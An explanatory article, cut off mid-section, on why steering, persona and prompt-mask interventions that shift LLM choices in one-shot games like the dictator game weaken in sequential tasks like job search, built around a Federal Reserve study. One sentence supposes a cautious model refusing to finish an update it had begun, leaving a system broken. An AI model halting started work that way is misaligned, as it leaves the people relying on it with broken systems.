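# Why Value Interventions That Work on Single Choices Weaken in Sequential Decisions

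## Single choices, sequential problems and interventions on a model's values

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies and researchers now also use these models to make decisions, such as when dividing a budget, judging an offer or working through a task with software tools. The models' choices show regular tendencies, such as a leaning towards equal splits or quick answers, and developers often want to alter them, for example to make a model fairer, more patient or safer. A *value intervention* is any change meant to alter such tendencies, whether by changing the text the model reads, changing the numbers inside the model as it runs, or training it further.

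Developers usually check a value intervention by comparing the model's answers to isolated questions with and without it. But many decisions that matter in practice come in sequences, where each choice changes what the model faces next, and an intervention that works well on isolated questions often works less well there. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) steered models readily in games about dividing money but only inconsistently in a job-search problem. The structure of the decisions partly explains this difference.

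### Choices that change what comes next

A *one-shot choice* is a decision that does not affect any later decision. In a *sequential decision problem*, each action changes the situations and options that follow. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a standard textbook on learning from reward, describes such a problem as a loop. At each step the decision maker, or agent, observes a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number that measures how good the immediate result was) and enters a new state. The full sequence of states, actions and observations in one run is a *trajectory*.

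The state is everything about the present situation that matters for choosing well from here on. If something that happened early in a run still affects the future, the state has to include it.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty drinks cans. The robot's state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, on a low charge, go back and recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. Searching finds the most cans and is safe on a high charge, but on a low charge it may drain the battery. A sensible policy may be to search when the charge is high and recharge when it is low. An observer who saw only the recharging would badly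 underestimate how much the robot gains from finding cans.

Payoffs arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The *discount factor* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agent puts on a payoff one period later. Economists write it as β, and machine learning researchers usually write it as γ. With β = 0.9, a payoff of 100 next period counts as 90 today, and the same payoff two periods away counts as 81. An agent with a higher β is more patient. The *continuation value* of an action is the expected worth of everything that follows its immediate payoff.

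### A two-period problem, solved backwards

Job search, in the form John McCall introduced in 1970, is the classic example in economics. Each period an unemployed worker receives a wage offer. She can accept it and keep that wage for good, or reject it, collect unemployment benefit and wait for another offer. Suppose there are only two periods, the benefit is 20 per period, and every offer is 10, 30, 50 or 80 with equal probability. The first offer is 30, and she must decide whether to accept it.

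Dynamic programming, the usual method for such problems, starts with the last period. No period follows the second, so a worker who is still unemployed then takes the larger of the offer and the benefit. She turns down an offer of 10, taking the benefit of 20 instead, and accepts any other offer. Entering the second period unemployed is therefore worth (20 + 30 + 50 + 80) / 4 = 45 on average.

With that number in hand, the first period becomes a simple comparison. Take β = 0.9:

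- Accepting pays 30 now and 30 next period, worth 30 + 0.9 × 30 = 57.
- Rejecting pays 20 now and gives an average of 45 next period, worth 20 + 0.9 × 45 = 60.5.

She should wait, although accepting pays more today. A less patient worker, with β = 0.5, should accept, because accepting is worth 45 and rejecting is worth 42.5. The two options are worth the same at β = 2/3.

The *reservation wage* is the lowest wage the searcher accepts, here about 31.8 for the patient worker and 28.3 for the impatient one. It also depends on the benefit. If the benefit rises from 20 to 25, rejecting becomes worth about 48.1 to the impatient worker, and she too turns down the offer of 30, even though her preferences have not changed.

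Many problems have no obvious last period, so nobody can start at the end. The *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, gets around this by defining the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + β · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) }

The value V of a state s is the highest total, across all actions a, of the immediate reward r plus the discounted average value of the next state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and P is the probability of reaching each one. Everything after the plus sign is the continuation value.

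For a job searcher with no final period, QuantEcon's *Job Search I*, an online economics lecture, uses this version:

v(w) = max { w / (1 − β), c + β · Σ v(w′) · q(w′) }

The first term is the value of earning the wage w forever, since w + βw + β²w + … = w / (1 − β). The second is the value of collecting the benefit c and then choosing well from the next offer onwards, where q(w′) is the probability of an offer w′. The lecture calls this whole second term the "continuation value", though the narrower sense of the name excludes the benefit. Because v appears on both sides, a computer starts from a guess, calculates the right-hand side and feeds the result back in until the values converge. With a benefit of 25, wages between 10 and 60 and β = 0.99, the reservation wage is about 47.3, and a lower β reduces it.

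The *dictator game* involves none of this. One player offers another a share p of a pot and keeps the rest, and the other player has no way to improve on the offer. The game then ends, so there is no later state, β multiplies zero, and patience cannot affect the choice. A purely self-interested player offers nothing, and a player who dislikes inequality strongly enough offers half. An intervention that changes the taste for equality can therefore affect the offer directly. In job search, patience affects the answer only through the continuation value, which also depends on the benefit and the spread of offers, and which must be calculated correctly.

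### Four kinds of intervention

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for adapting a model by where they act. Prompts change the input. Steering changes the *activations*, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. Fine-tuning changes the *weights*, the stored numbers set during training. Removing a prompt or a steering vector restores the original model, but fine-tuning is hard to undo.

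*Prompt masking* keeps the mathematics of a problem but changes the situation it describes. Cook and colleagues rewrote the dictator game as a story about a currency trader who decides what discount to offer an institutional buyer. The trader makes the most money by offering no discount, just as the dictator does by offering nothing. Models' training data includes a good deal of writing about the dictator game, and the disguise seems to work partly by making models less likely to draw on it.

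A *persona prompt* adds a character without changing the problem. One of the study's prompts tells the model to think like a 54-year-old secretary and describes her temperament and working habits. Any effect depends on what the model has learned about how such a person would choose, and on how far it applies that knowledge to the problem.

A *steering vector*, which the Federal Reserve study calls a control vector, acts directly on a model's internal state when applied, rather than through the wording of a prompt. At each of its layers, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of these lists. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) finds such a direction by running two opposed prompts, such as "love" and "hate", through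 the model, recording the activations for each at one layer, and subtracting one set from the other.

A single pair also picks up accidents of wording, so a later method, contrastive activation addition, averages over many pairs. In the form that *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) gives, with simplified notation, the computation is:

v = average over all pairs of [ h(x₊) − h(x₋) ]

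h′ = h + α · v

Here x₊ and x₋ are the two prompts of a pair, h(·) is the activation at the chosen layer on the prompt's last token, and α is the strength. In the Federal Reserve study, one prompt begins "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and the other begins "You are a fair and equitable agent". Both continue with the same trading problem.

Suppose a layer held only three numbers per token, instead of the thousands in a real model. One pair of prompts gives (5, 2, 1) for the self-interested prompt and (1, 2, 3) for the fair one, a difference of (4, 0, −2). Another pair gives a difference of (2, 2, 0). The average of the two differences, (3, 1, −1), is the steering vector. With α = 0.5, the software adds (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) to the activations while the model answers a new question, which should push the answer towards self-interest. With α = −0.5, it subtracts the same amount, which should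 push the answer towards fairness.

The strength α has no natural unit, and researchers have to find a useful value by trial. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measures behaviour across a range of strengths. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the strength before testing and compares the result with random vectors of matching size. This comparison is useful because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. Strength can also vary within a reply. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that constant steering could make a model repeat a single word or get a multi-step calculation wrong, and proposed steering that starts strong and weakens with each token.

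*Fine-tuning* continues the model's training. Trainers can use demonstrations, which pair prompts with the responses they want, and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. They can also use human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and trainers fit a separate reward model to predict which reply people will prefer. Trainers then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly on the reward model. A newer variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

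Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that this preference training is itself a single-step decision problem. The prompt is the only state, the whole reply is the action, and the episode ends once the reply is scored. The training maximizes the expected score of one reply and needs no discount factor, whereas training a model as an agent maximizes the discounted sum of rewards over a trajectory. Human raters may well reward a reply that reasons carefully about the future, but the episode has no later state to show whether the reasoning was right.

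### What it means for an effect to degrade

Researchers who report that an intervention degrades in sequential problems may mean that its effect shrinks. For example, an intervention for patience might greatly change a model's choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, but raise its reservation wage only from 28 to 29.

They may also mean that the effect becomes unpredictable in size or direction. The same vector at the same strength might raise the reservation wage by five under one description of the problem and lower it by five under another. The average change would then be zero, and a tester who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that the vector did nothing.

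Finally, an intervention's effect may persist at every step and still fail to produce the intended result over the whole run. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Similarly, a model made more cautious might refuse to finish a risky software update it had already begun, leaving the system broken. Each refusal, judged alone, would count as evidence that the intervention worked. Compounding errors, mistakes that lead to states where further mistakes are more likely or more harmful, can also prevent the intended result.

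### One reply about a sequence, and a real run

A prompt can describe a sequential problem but ask for only one decision. The job-search prompt in the Federal Reserve study states the benefit, the distribution of offers, the chance that the process ends in any period, and one current wage. The model replies with accept or reject, and the exchange ends. The researchers repeat the question with other wages and infer a policy from the answers. This is a fair test of how a model treats the future, because the right answer depends on a continuation value. But the model loses nothing by rejecting an offer, and rejection doesn't lead to another offer.

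WebShop, a simulated online store that *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses as an example, is a sequential problem. The model reads an instruction and the current web page and outputs a search or a click. The store returns the next page and a reward, and the model chooses again, given the whole history of pages and actions. Researchers commonly count everything the model writes in one call as a single action, as *Agent Lightning* (2025) does, so a run consists of many replies. The model also sees only part of the state, because the store displays one page at a time and not everything it holds.

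The experimenters choose the states in the job-search questions and write each question to be complete and well-formed, but in the store the model's earlier actions help determine which states it faces. After clicking on the wrong product, the model must decide what to do on that product's page, with the mistaken click still in its context. Replies to separate questions can show that an effect has shrunk or become erratic. They predict the outcome of a run only if the questions covered the states the run will reach and the model chooses the same way with its past actions in its context.

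## The Federal Reserve experiment on fairness and patience

Cook and colleagues applied the same three interventions (prompt masks, personas and steering vectors) to a one-shot choice about fairness and a sequential problem about patience. Their main tests covered eight models from Mistral, Microsoft, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. All eight are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Researchers need that access to steer a model's activations. The team used Meta's much larger Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick only in some of the dictator-game tests.

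### What the models offered

In the simplest dictator prompt, the model offers the user a share p of a pot of money. If the user refuses, the model keeps the whole pot. The researchers varied the size of the pot and asked for a rationale in some prompts. Depending on the prompt, the model played directly, took the role of "Player A" in a game between two people, or advised Player A.

Most models offered about half the pot. When playing directly, Phi 4 offered about 54% and OLMo 2 about 51%, while Gemma 3 offered nothing. The size of the pot hardly affected the share they offered, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a consistent preference.

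Some models made very different offers depending on the perspective in the prompt. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44% as Player A but only 1% when advising Player A. However, the adviser prompt also includes a reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible, while the other two prompts include no goal. The reminder may account for as much of the drop as the change of role.

As a check, the researchers also ran a "pie game", in which the other player chooses which share to take. Even a selfish player should divide the pot equally in this game, because the other player will take the larger share. All the models, including Gemma 3, offered roughly half, so Gemma's zeros in the dictator game were not just a habit of answering zero.

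The models' rationales suggest that their offers reflect more than a taste for equality. Phi 4 justified offering 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of that size, and Gemma 3 wrote that it was betting the other player would take something rather than nothing. Both arguments apply to the ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the dictator game, the proposer has no strategic reason to consider whether the other player is likely to accept.

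### Estimating the dislike of inequality

To turn offers into a preference, Cook and colleagues fitted a standard model of inequality aversion that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. With η for the weight on envy, since β already stands for the discount factor, the value of offering a share p is:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − η · max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the money the proposer keeps. The second is a penalty for keeping more than the other player gets, and the third is a penalty for keeping less. The researchers added random noise to these values and looked for the weights that made the observed offers most probable.

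Only α matters for offers below half. Raising the offer by one percentage point reduces the proposer's share by one point and the gap between the players by two. If α is 0.4, offering nothing is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and offering half is worth 0.5, so the proposer offers nothing. If α is 1, offering nothing is worth 0, so the proposer offers half. The preferred offer changes at α = 0.5, so an intervention that moves a model's α past that value can change its offer from nothing to half, or the reverse.

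The paper lists the estimates as logarithms. Converted to ordinary units, α ranges from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, except for Llama 4 Maverick, at about 0.17. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers did not vary. For comparison, the paper cites human values of about 0.42 for α and 0.49 for the weight on envy, from a 2022 meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi, and concludes that most of the models show more aversion to inequality than people do.

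*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) follows the usual notation, in which α is the dislike of having less than the other player (typically 0.6 to 1.0 in humans) and β is the dislike of having more (typically 0.2 to 0.3). Cook and colleagues instead use α for the dislike of having more, and they do not say whether they switched the human figures to match. Every model except Maverick and Gemma 3 has an α above all of these human values, so its estimate is higher than the human one either way. The size of the difference is less certain, because any α above 0.5 makes an even split the best offer, and only the scatter of offers around that split separates an estimate of 1.5 from one of 3.7.

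### Changing the offers

Masking moved most models towards self-interest, by amounts that depended on the story. In the undisguised game, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 both advised Player A to offer a little over half. When the researchers disguised the game as a landlord deciding how much to cut a tenant's rent, OLMo 2 recommended about 22% and Phi 4 about 16%. In a story about selling leftover yen to an acquaintance, OLMo 2 recommended about 39% and Phi 4 recommended 53%. Gemma 3 became more generous, moving from an offer of nothing to a rent cut of about 13%. Both Llama 4 models dropped to zero in the currency stories.

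A mask hides the game's name, but it also brings its own social norms, which may change what a reasonable answer is. Few people would expect a currency trader to give away half a position, but some landlords do lower the rent for a good tenant. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) instead uses several neutral rewordings of the same dictator game, which makes it easier to separate a model's preference from the effects of particular wording.

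For the persona tests, the researchers drew 60 fictional people from a dataset that NVIDIA built to resemble the US population. They collected about 25,000 offers from each model and calculated the share of the variation in offers that the choice of persona explained. This share was about 65% for Gemma 3 (the paper's table gives 0.648, but its text gives 69%) and below 6% for every other model. Most models took on the persona's voice but kept their own offer. For example, as "Kathleen", an accountant, Mistral Small 3.1 explained in professional language why it would offer 45%.

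These personas describe a person's age, schooling, work and temperament, but most include nothing about how the person feels about equal shares. The weak result is therefore evidence about demographic descriptions, and it doesn't show that a model would ignore a plain instruction to value equality.

The researchers built the steering vector from prompts set in the currency-trader story, then applied it to the ordinary dictator game, sampling about 100 answers at each steering strength. Positive strengths moved offers towards zero and negative strengths moved them towards half, so the vector worked on wording not used to build it. Gemma 3 also moved towards equal splits, but only at extreme strengths. Offers shifted only slightly in the trader story, probably because most were already close to zero.

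The paper plots the distribution of offers but does not tabulate the size of the effect for each model. When the researchers turned off random sampling, small changes in the intervention's strength could produce large jumps in the answer, so they smoothed those curves to make them readable.

Other experiments support the finding that vectors can change one-shot generosity. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a vector derived from the dictator game also increased contributions to a shared fund and investments in a game about trust. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), an altruism vector raised the average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55. But applying the vector strongly in the opposite direction made the model more generous again, so even in one-shot games, a vector that increases generosity does not necessarily reduce it when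 reversed.

### The job-search questions

The baseline job-search prompt casts the model as an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit b and has a fixed chance of dying in each period. Many models identified this as the McCall problem, so the researchers wrote two masks to disguise it. In the "market game", the model is a seller with one unit of a good and a reserve price of b. In the "asset game", it owns a financial instrument that pays a dividend of b per period, and buyers offer a different payment per period in exchange for it. The risk of death becomes the risk that the game ends or the market collapses.

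The market game changes the setting, but it may also change how a model interprets the task. A seller's reserve price is ordinarily the lowest price she will take. A model that used this meaning would accept any offer above b, as would a completely impatient worker. The prompt goes on to explain the payoffs correctly, but an answer based on the ordinary meaning would look like impatience in the results.

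In the study, an "experiment" is a combination of one wording, one set of economic values and a schedule of wages. The paper does not list the wages or give the number in each schedule, so readers cannot tell how precisely an experiment could locate a reservation wage.

The job search task presents each wage in a separate prompt, so the model never makes a series of decisions in which errors could compound. The interventions therefore weakened within single replies.

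### From yes and no to a discount factor

The researchers could observe only acceptances and rejections, so they had to infer patience from those choices. They first checked whether models accepted wages below the benefit, which nobody should do, since the worker could earn more by doing nothing. Nearly every model did so at least occasionally, and larger models generally did so less often. OLMo 2 also made this mistake rarely, but only because it turned down most offers.

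Next they looked for a reservation wage. The models made occasional slips on both sides of their apparent threshold, so the researchers fitted a switch point with one probability of acceptance below it and another above it. They counted an experiment as having a reservation wage if it met three conditions:

- The switch point described the answers better than a single constant rate of acceptance, after a statistical penalty for the extra parameters.
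- The model accepted more often above the switch point than below it.
- The model made errors less than 50% of the time on each side.

The last condition is lenient. A model that accepted 40% of the offers below the switch point and 60% of those above it could pass, provided there were enough answers to detect the difference. The paper describes this condition as largely a matter of taste.

Gemma 3 had a reservation wage in nearly every experiment, and the two Mistral Small models had one almost as often. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost any offer and usually failed. The two versions of Phi 4 trained for extended reasoning did worse than the ordinary version, which is surprising for a problem where calculation helps.

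Finally, the researchers looked for a discount factor that would make a McCall searcher choose the same reservation wage as the language model. Often none existed, in many cases because the language model's reservation wage was below the benefit, which a McCall searcher would not choose at any discount factor. Judging by the number of experiments in the paper's regressions, the researchers recovered a discount factor in 874 of Gemma 3's 1,080 experiments with a reservation wage, 700 of Phi 4's 1,029, and 324 of Phi 4 Reasoning's 758. They report no estimates for Mistral v0.3.

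Average discount factors mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Within a single model and wording, the standard deviation was usually 0.2 to 0.3. This spread makes interventions harder to assess, because if a vector raised β by 0.1, the change would be well within the normal variation between experiments.

Some of the variation depended on the economic details. Gemma 3's estimated β was about 0.26 lower when the benefit exceeded the average wage, although a stable preference for earlier or later money shouldn't depend on the benefit. Most models' reservation wages also barely changed with the odds of survival or the spread of wages, so the models may not have been weighing the future at all.

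The estimates are also hard to believe as literal measures of patience. The baseline prompt counts time in days, so a daily discount factor of 0.8 makes a dollar a week from now worth 21 cents. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, tested models on a simpler choice, using a standard questionnaire that offers a smaller sum now or a larger one later. They found that their models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. At the rates they report, a dollar in a week is worth at least about 97 cents. The two studies used different models, but a gap this large suggests that the job-search estimates reflect something besides patience.

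### The same interventions in both tasks

The table compares the models for which Cook and colleagues estimated discount factors. The persona columns give the share of variation that the persona explains. The last two columns give the discount factor that the paper's regression implies when the benefit is no higher than the mean wage and the other economic details are at their averages.

| Model | Persona effect, dictator game | Persona effect, job search | β, asset game | β, job-search wording |
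|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 64.8% | 1.3% | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | not in the table of results | 6.2% | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.6% | 2.0% | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Phi 4 | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The difference in how much personas mattered between the two tasks comes almost entirely from Gemma 3, where the persona explained 64.8% of the variation in offers but 1.3% in job search. The other models barely responded to personas in either task. The paper suggests that the descriptions may not convey how patient or risk-tolerant a person is. That seems plausible, since a human reader would also struggle to infer a secretary's discount factor from her working habits.

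The effect of masks did not shrink in job search, but a developer could not have predicted its direction. Compared with the asset game, the plain job-search wording raised Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor by 0.464 and lowered OLMo 2's by 0.516. Both changes were much larger than the effects of the economic details.

Cook and colleagues suggest that the job-search wording leads models to draw on what economists have written about the McCall problem. In their account, most models are naturally impatient and this knowledge makes them more patient, whereas OLMo 2 and Phi 4 are naturally patient and become less so. This explanation is difficult to test because it can account for a change in either direction, and they acknowledge that there may be other explanations.

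The comparison also leaves out every experiment in which no discount factor fitted the answers. If a mask made a model's choices less coherent, some of its experiments would drop out, and the average for the rest could change even if the model's patience stayed the same. OLMo 2's large change, for instance, is based on only 186 experiments, compared with 874 for Gemma 3.

For steering, the researchers built one vector for patience and another for risk tolerance, because the game might end, which makes waiting risky as well as slow. Neither vector worked consistently or was clearly better than the other. With the risk vector, they could move Phi 4's estimated discount factor across a wide range, up to about 0.85, but Gemma 3 stayed almost unchanged at every strength they tried.

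This is the study's most direct evidence that steering weakens in a sequential problem, but it's not very strong. The paper plots results for only Gemma 3 and Phi 4, with one of the two vectors and one wording. Steering had also had little effect on Gemma 3 in the dictator game, except at extreme strengths, while Phi 4 responded in both tasks, so the difference between the two models is at least as clear as the difference between the two tasks.

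### What else changed between the tasks

The dictator game and the job-search problem differ both in structure and in the value the researchers tried to steer. The fairness vector worked in the first and the patience vector failed in the second. This could be because steering is harder in sequential problems, but it could equally be because patience is harder to steer than fairness. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to steer patience in a one-shot choice and fairness in a sequential one, using the same models.

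The prompts also differ in how much they leave to the model's preferences. When a model plays the dictator game directly, the prompt gives it no goal, but the baseline job-search prompt instructs the model to maximize its lifetime income, and the two masks describe similar goals. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would discount the next day only by the chance of dying first. Its answers would not reflect any patience of its own, and a vector could change them only by making the model follow the instruction less well or calculate differently. A low discount factor therefore departs from the task, though it may also reflect a preference.

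The steering vectors also differed in how directly they implied an answer. In the dictator game, a "fair and equitable" agent would obviously offer half and a "rationally optimizing" one should offer zero, so the description nearly gives the answer. But a patient worker offered 180 still has to work out whether a better offer is likely to come.

Cook and colleagues suspect two general reasons for the weaker results. Preferences may become less coherent and harder to manipulate as a task becomes more complex. A model may also store a preference like patience across many parts of its internal representation, so that a single direction cannot capture it. The study tests neither explanation. It has no simple version of the patience task to compare with the complex one, and it does not measure how concentrated the representations of fairness and patience are inside the models.

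### Evidence from other models and tasks

No one appears to have published a rerun of the job-search task on a stronger model, but several 2026 studies vary one of the things that Cook and colleagues changed together.

Steering can change a model's patience when the choice is simple. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built a vector from pairs of short-term and long-term answers to everyday questions, then asked Qwen3-32B to choose between a sum now and a larger sum later. Without steering, the later sum had to be about 2.7 times the immediate one, on average across delays of an hour to ten years, for the model to be indifferent between them. The strongest steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.3, and the strongest towards the long term lowered it to 1.1. Random vectors of the same size had smaller and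 less consistent effects. The strongest steering was very large relative to the model's normal activations, but weaker steering shifted its preferences in the same directions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also shifted the preferences of a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, in both directions.

Attitudes to risk show a similar pattern. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), steering smoothly shifted the point at which a model switched to the riskier option in a lottery, whereas prompts tended to produce all-or-nothing changes. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned an open model to preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investment portfolios closely matched the targets. Together, these results make it unlikely that the vectors failed in job search because patience and risk tolerance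 can't be steered at all. They don't show whether the models that Cook and colleagues used would have responded to a better vector.

Having to calculate may weaken steering even in a single decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. The prompts specified how bad each kind of mistake was, so the models had to combine that severity with the probability of disease. Their choices usually moved in the intended direction, but often too little or too far. Even GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning moved the wrong way in 12.5% of the settings. No further decisions followed, so planning ahead cannot explain the failures. This fits the suggestion that complexity weakens steering, and implies that a sequence is only one source of complexity.

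Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested three newer models of 27 to 31 billion parameters in the closest follow-up, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They estimated each model's preferences from 15 sets of one-shot choices, and again from three games of up to five rounds in which players contribute to a common good, prevent a shared loss or draw on a limited resource. Unlike the job-search questions, these games carry the history of play from one round to the next.

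Without any instruction about values, the models weighted their own payoff and their partner's about equally in the one-shot choices but gave almost all the weight to their own in the games. The mismatch also appeared in the final round, where the models earned more for themselves than expected from their one-shot choices. A failure to plan ahead cannot explain that result, because there were no later rounds to plan for. The models seem to have treated the game as a different kind of situation, perhaps because it had an opponent and a score.

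Instructions about values, however, carried over well to the games. Abels and colleagues wrote personas that stated what the agent should care about, such as its own earnings, its partner's earnings, equality or the environment. The priorities they inferred from play correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92 across the three games, slightly higher than the 0.83 in the one-shot choices. Cook and colleagues got a very different result with secretaries and accountants, and the content of the personas is a likely reason. The games were also easier than job search in one respect, because the prompt stated exactly how the partner would behave.

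High correlations can hide errors in particular cases. The models separated extreme personas clearly but moderate ones poorly. In the games, personas that should have put a third of their weight on money ended up at 0.47, and those that should have put half ended up at 0.48. An agent told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in the game about preventing a shared loss, but only 0.42 in the game about a limited resource, where its choices in each round determined how much was left for the next.

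## Why a shift in preference is not a shift in action when the future matters

In the dictator game, keeping more of the pot is more selfish whatever the pot's size, so a steering vector that makes a model offer less makes it act more selfishly in every instance. In job search, no single act is always the patient one. Patient and impatient searchers both reject low offers and accept high ones, and they differ only in the lowest offer they will accept. A vector that makes a model reject more offers of every size therefore doesn't make it patient.

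Patience is visible here only in a *state-dependent policy*, one whose action varies with the state, which here is the wage on offer. A change in patience should alter the response to only some wages.

### How patience sets the reservation wage

Suppose every wage offer between 0 and 100 is equally likely. The worker gets no unemployment benefit, and the search has no final period. Accepting a wage w is then worth w / (1 − β).

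At the reservation wage R, accepting and rejecting are worth the same. A worker who rejects gets nothing now. Next period she accepts the new offer w′ if it is above R. Otherwise she goes on searching, which is worth exactly as much as accepting R. So:

R / (1 − β) = β · E[max(w′, R)] / (1 − β)

E stands for the average over all possible offers. The factor 1 − β cancels, which leaves R = β · E[max(w′, R)].

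To find the average, write r for R/100. The new offer falls below R with probability r, and then counts as R. It lands above R with probability 1 − r, and then averages halfway between R and 100. As a fraction of 100, the overall average is r² + (1 − r)(1 + r)/2, or (1 + r²)/2. Hence r = β(1 + r²)/2, a quadratic equation with one solution below 1:

R/100 = (1 − √(1 − β²)) / β

| Discount factor β | Reservation wage | β needed to raise the reservation wage by 10 |
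|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 63 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 72 | 0.98 |

An intervention that raised a model's β from 0.8 to 0.95 should change its answer only for offers between 50 and 72. A worker with either β would reject an offer of 40 and accept one of 80. If the model also began rejecting offers of 95, something would have gone wrong, because only a worker with a β of about 0.999 would reject an offer that high.

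The last column shows that the same push can correspond to different changes in patience. A 10-point rise in the threshold means a change in β from 0.5 to 0.65 for one worker and from 0.8 to 0.88 for another. The second change is smaller in β but larger in 1 / (1 − β), a rough measure of how many periods count in the worker's decision. This measure rises from 2 to 2.8 for the first worker and from 5 to 8.5 for the second.

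A steering vector might instead add a fixed amount to the appeal of rejecting, say 50 in lifetime income. Suppose the worker doesn't expect the same push in later periods. Accepting a wage w is worth (w − R) / (1 − β) more than rejecting it, so the push raises her threshold by 50 × (1 − β). That is 25 points when β is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.8 and 2.5 when it is 0.95.

### A push that imitates patience in one market

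If the worker does expect the push in every period, it acts like an unemployment benefit. With β = 0.5, a benefit of 37.5 raises her reservation wage from 27 to 50. A worker with β = 0.8 and no benefit also has a reservation wage of 50, so in this market the two workers accept and reject the same offers.

The two workers' thresholds differ once the range of wages changes. If wages run from 0 to 200, the patient worker raises her threshold to 100, but the pushed worker raises hers only to 76. If wages run from 0 to 50, the patient worker lowers hers to 25, but the pushed worker lowers hers only to 39. The pushed worker therefore settles too early in a rich market and holds out too long in a poor one. A tester who used a single range of wages could not tell the two workers apart.

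The discount factors that Cook and colleagues estimated changed with the benefit and, for several models, with the average wage. A fixed leaning towards one answer could also explain these changes, but so could miscalculation.

### The argument from immediate appeal

These examples suggest a general argument for why interventions built on one-shot choices weaken in sequential problems:

1. A one-shot example contains two replies and nothing that follows from them, so the replies differ only in how appealing each is in itself.
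2. An intervention built from such examples changes this immediate appeal and leaves the model's estimate of continuation value alone.
3. In a sequential problem, the best action depends on the immediate reward plus the discounted continuation value.
4. A change in preference should change the continuation value as well, because it changes what the agent will do later and how much it cares about the results.

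If all four hold, the intervention updates half of the calculation, and the resulting action fits neither the old preference nor the new one.

A half-finished update can have a large effect. Suppose we raise the worker's β from 0.5 to 0.8. Her threshold should rise from 27 to 50. But if she applies the new weight only to the step from this period to the next, and still uses the old one for everything after that, accepting a wage w is worth 2.6w and rejecting it is worth about 86. Her threshold therefore rises only to 33. She would seem to have resisted the intervention, even though it changed her preference by the full amount at one point in the calculation.

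The claim about one-shot examples describes common practice fairly well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows a sample from a dataset for steering myopia. The sample contains two copies of a prompt that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, one already answered with the letter for the immediate payment and the other with the letter for the later one. 250 such samples produce the steering vector. The wait is part of the wording of an option, so the model never has to predict what will happen during that week.

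The claims about sequential problems follow from the Bellman equation, but the claim that an intervention changes only immediate appeal is much less certain. A language model doesn't have separate, labelled parts for immediate rewards and continuation values, so a vector built from one-shot answers may affect both.

### Bonuses for single steps

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced a similar problem with reward shaping, which adds rewards for promising steps to speed up learning. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which of these added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Klassen (2016) explains their result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* using the example of a bicycle that moves along four positions towards a goal.

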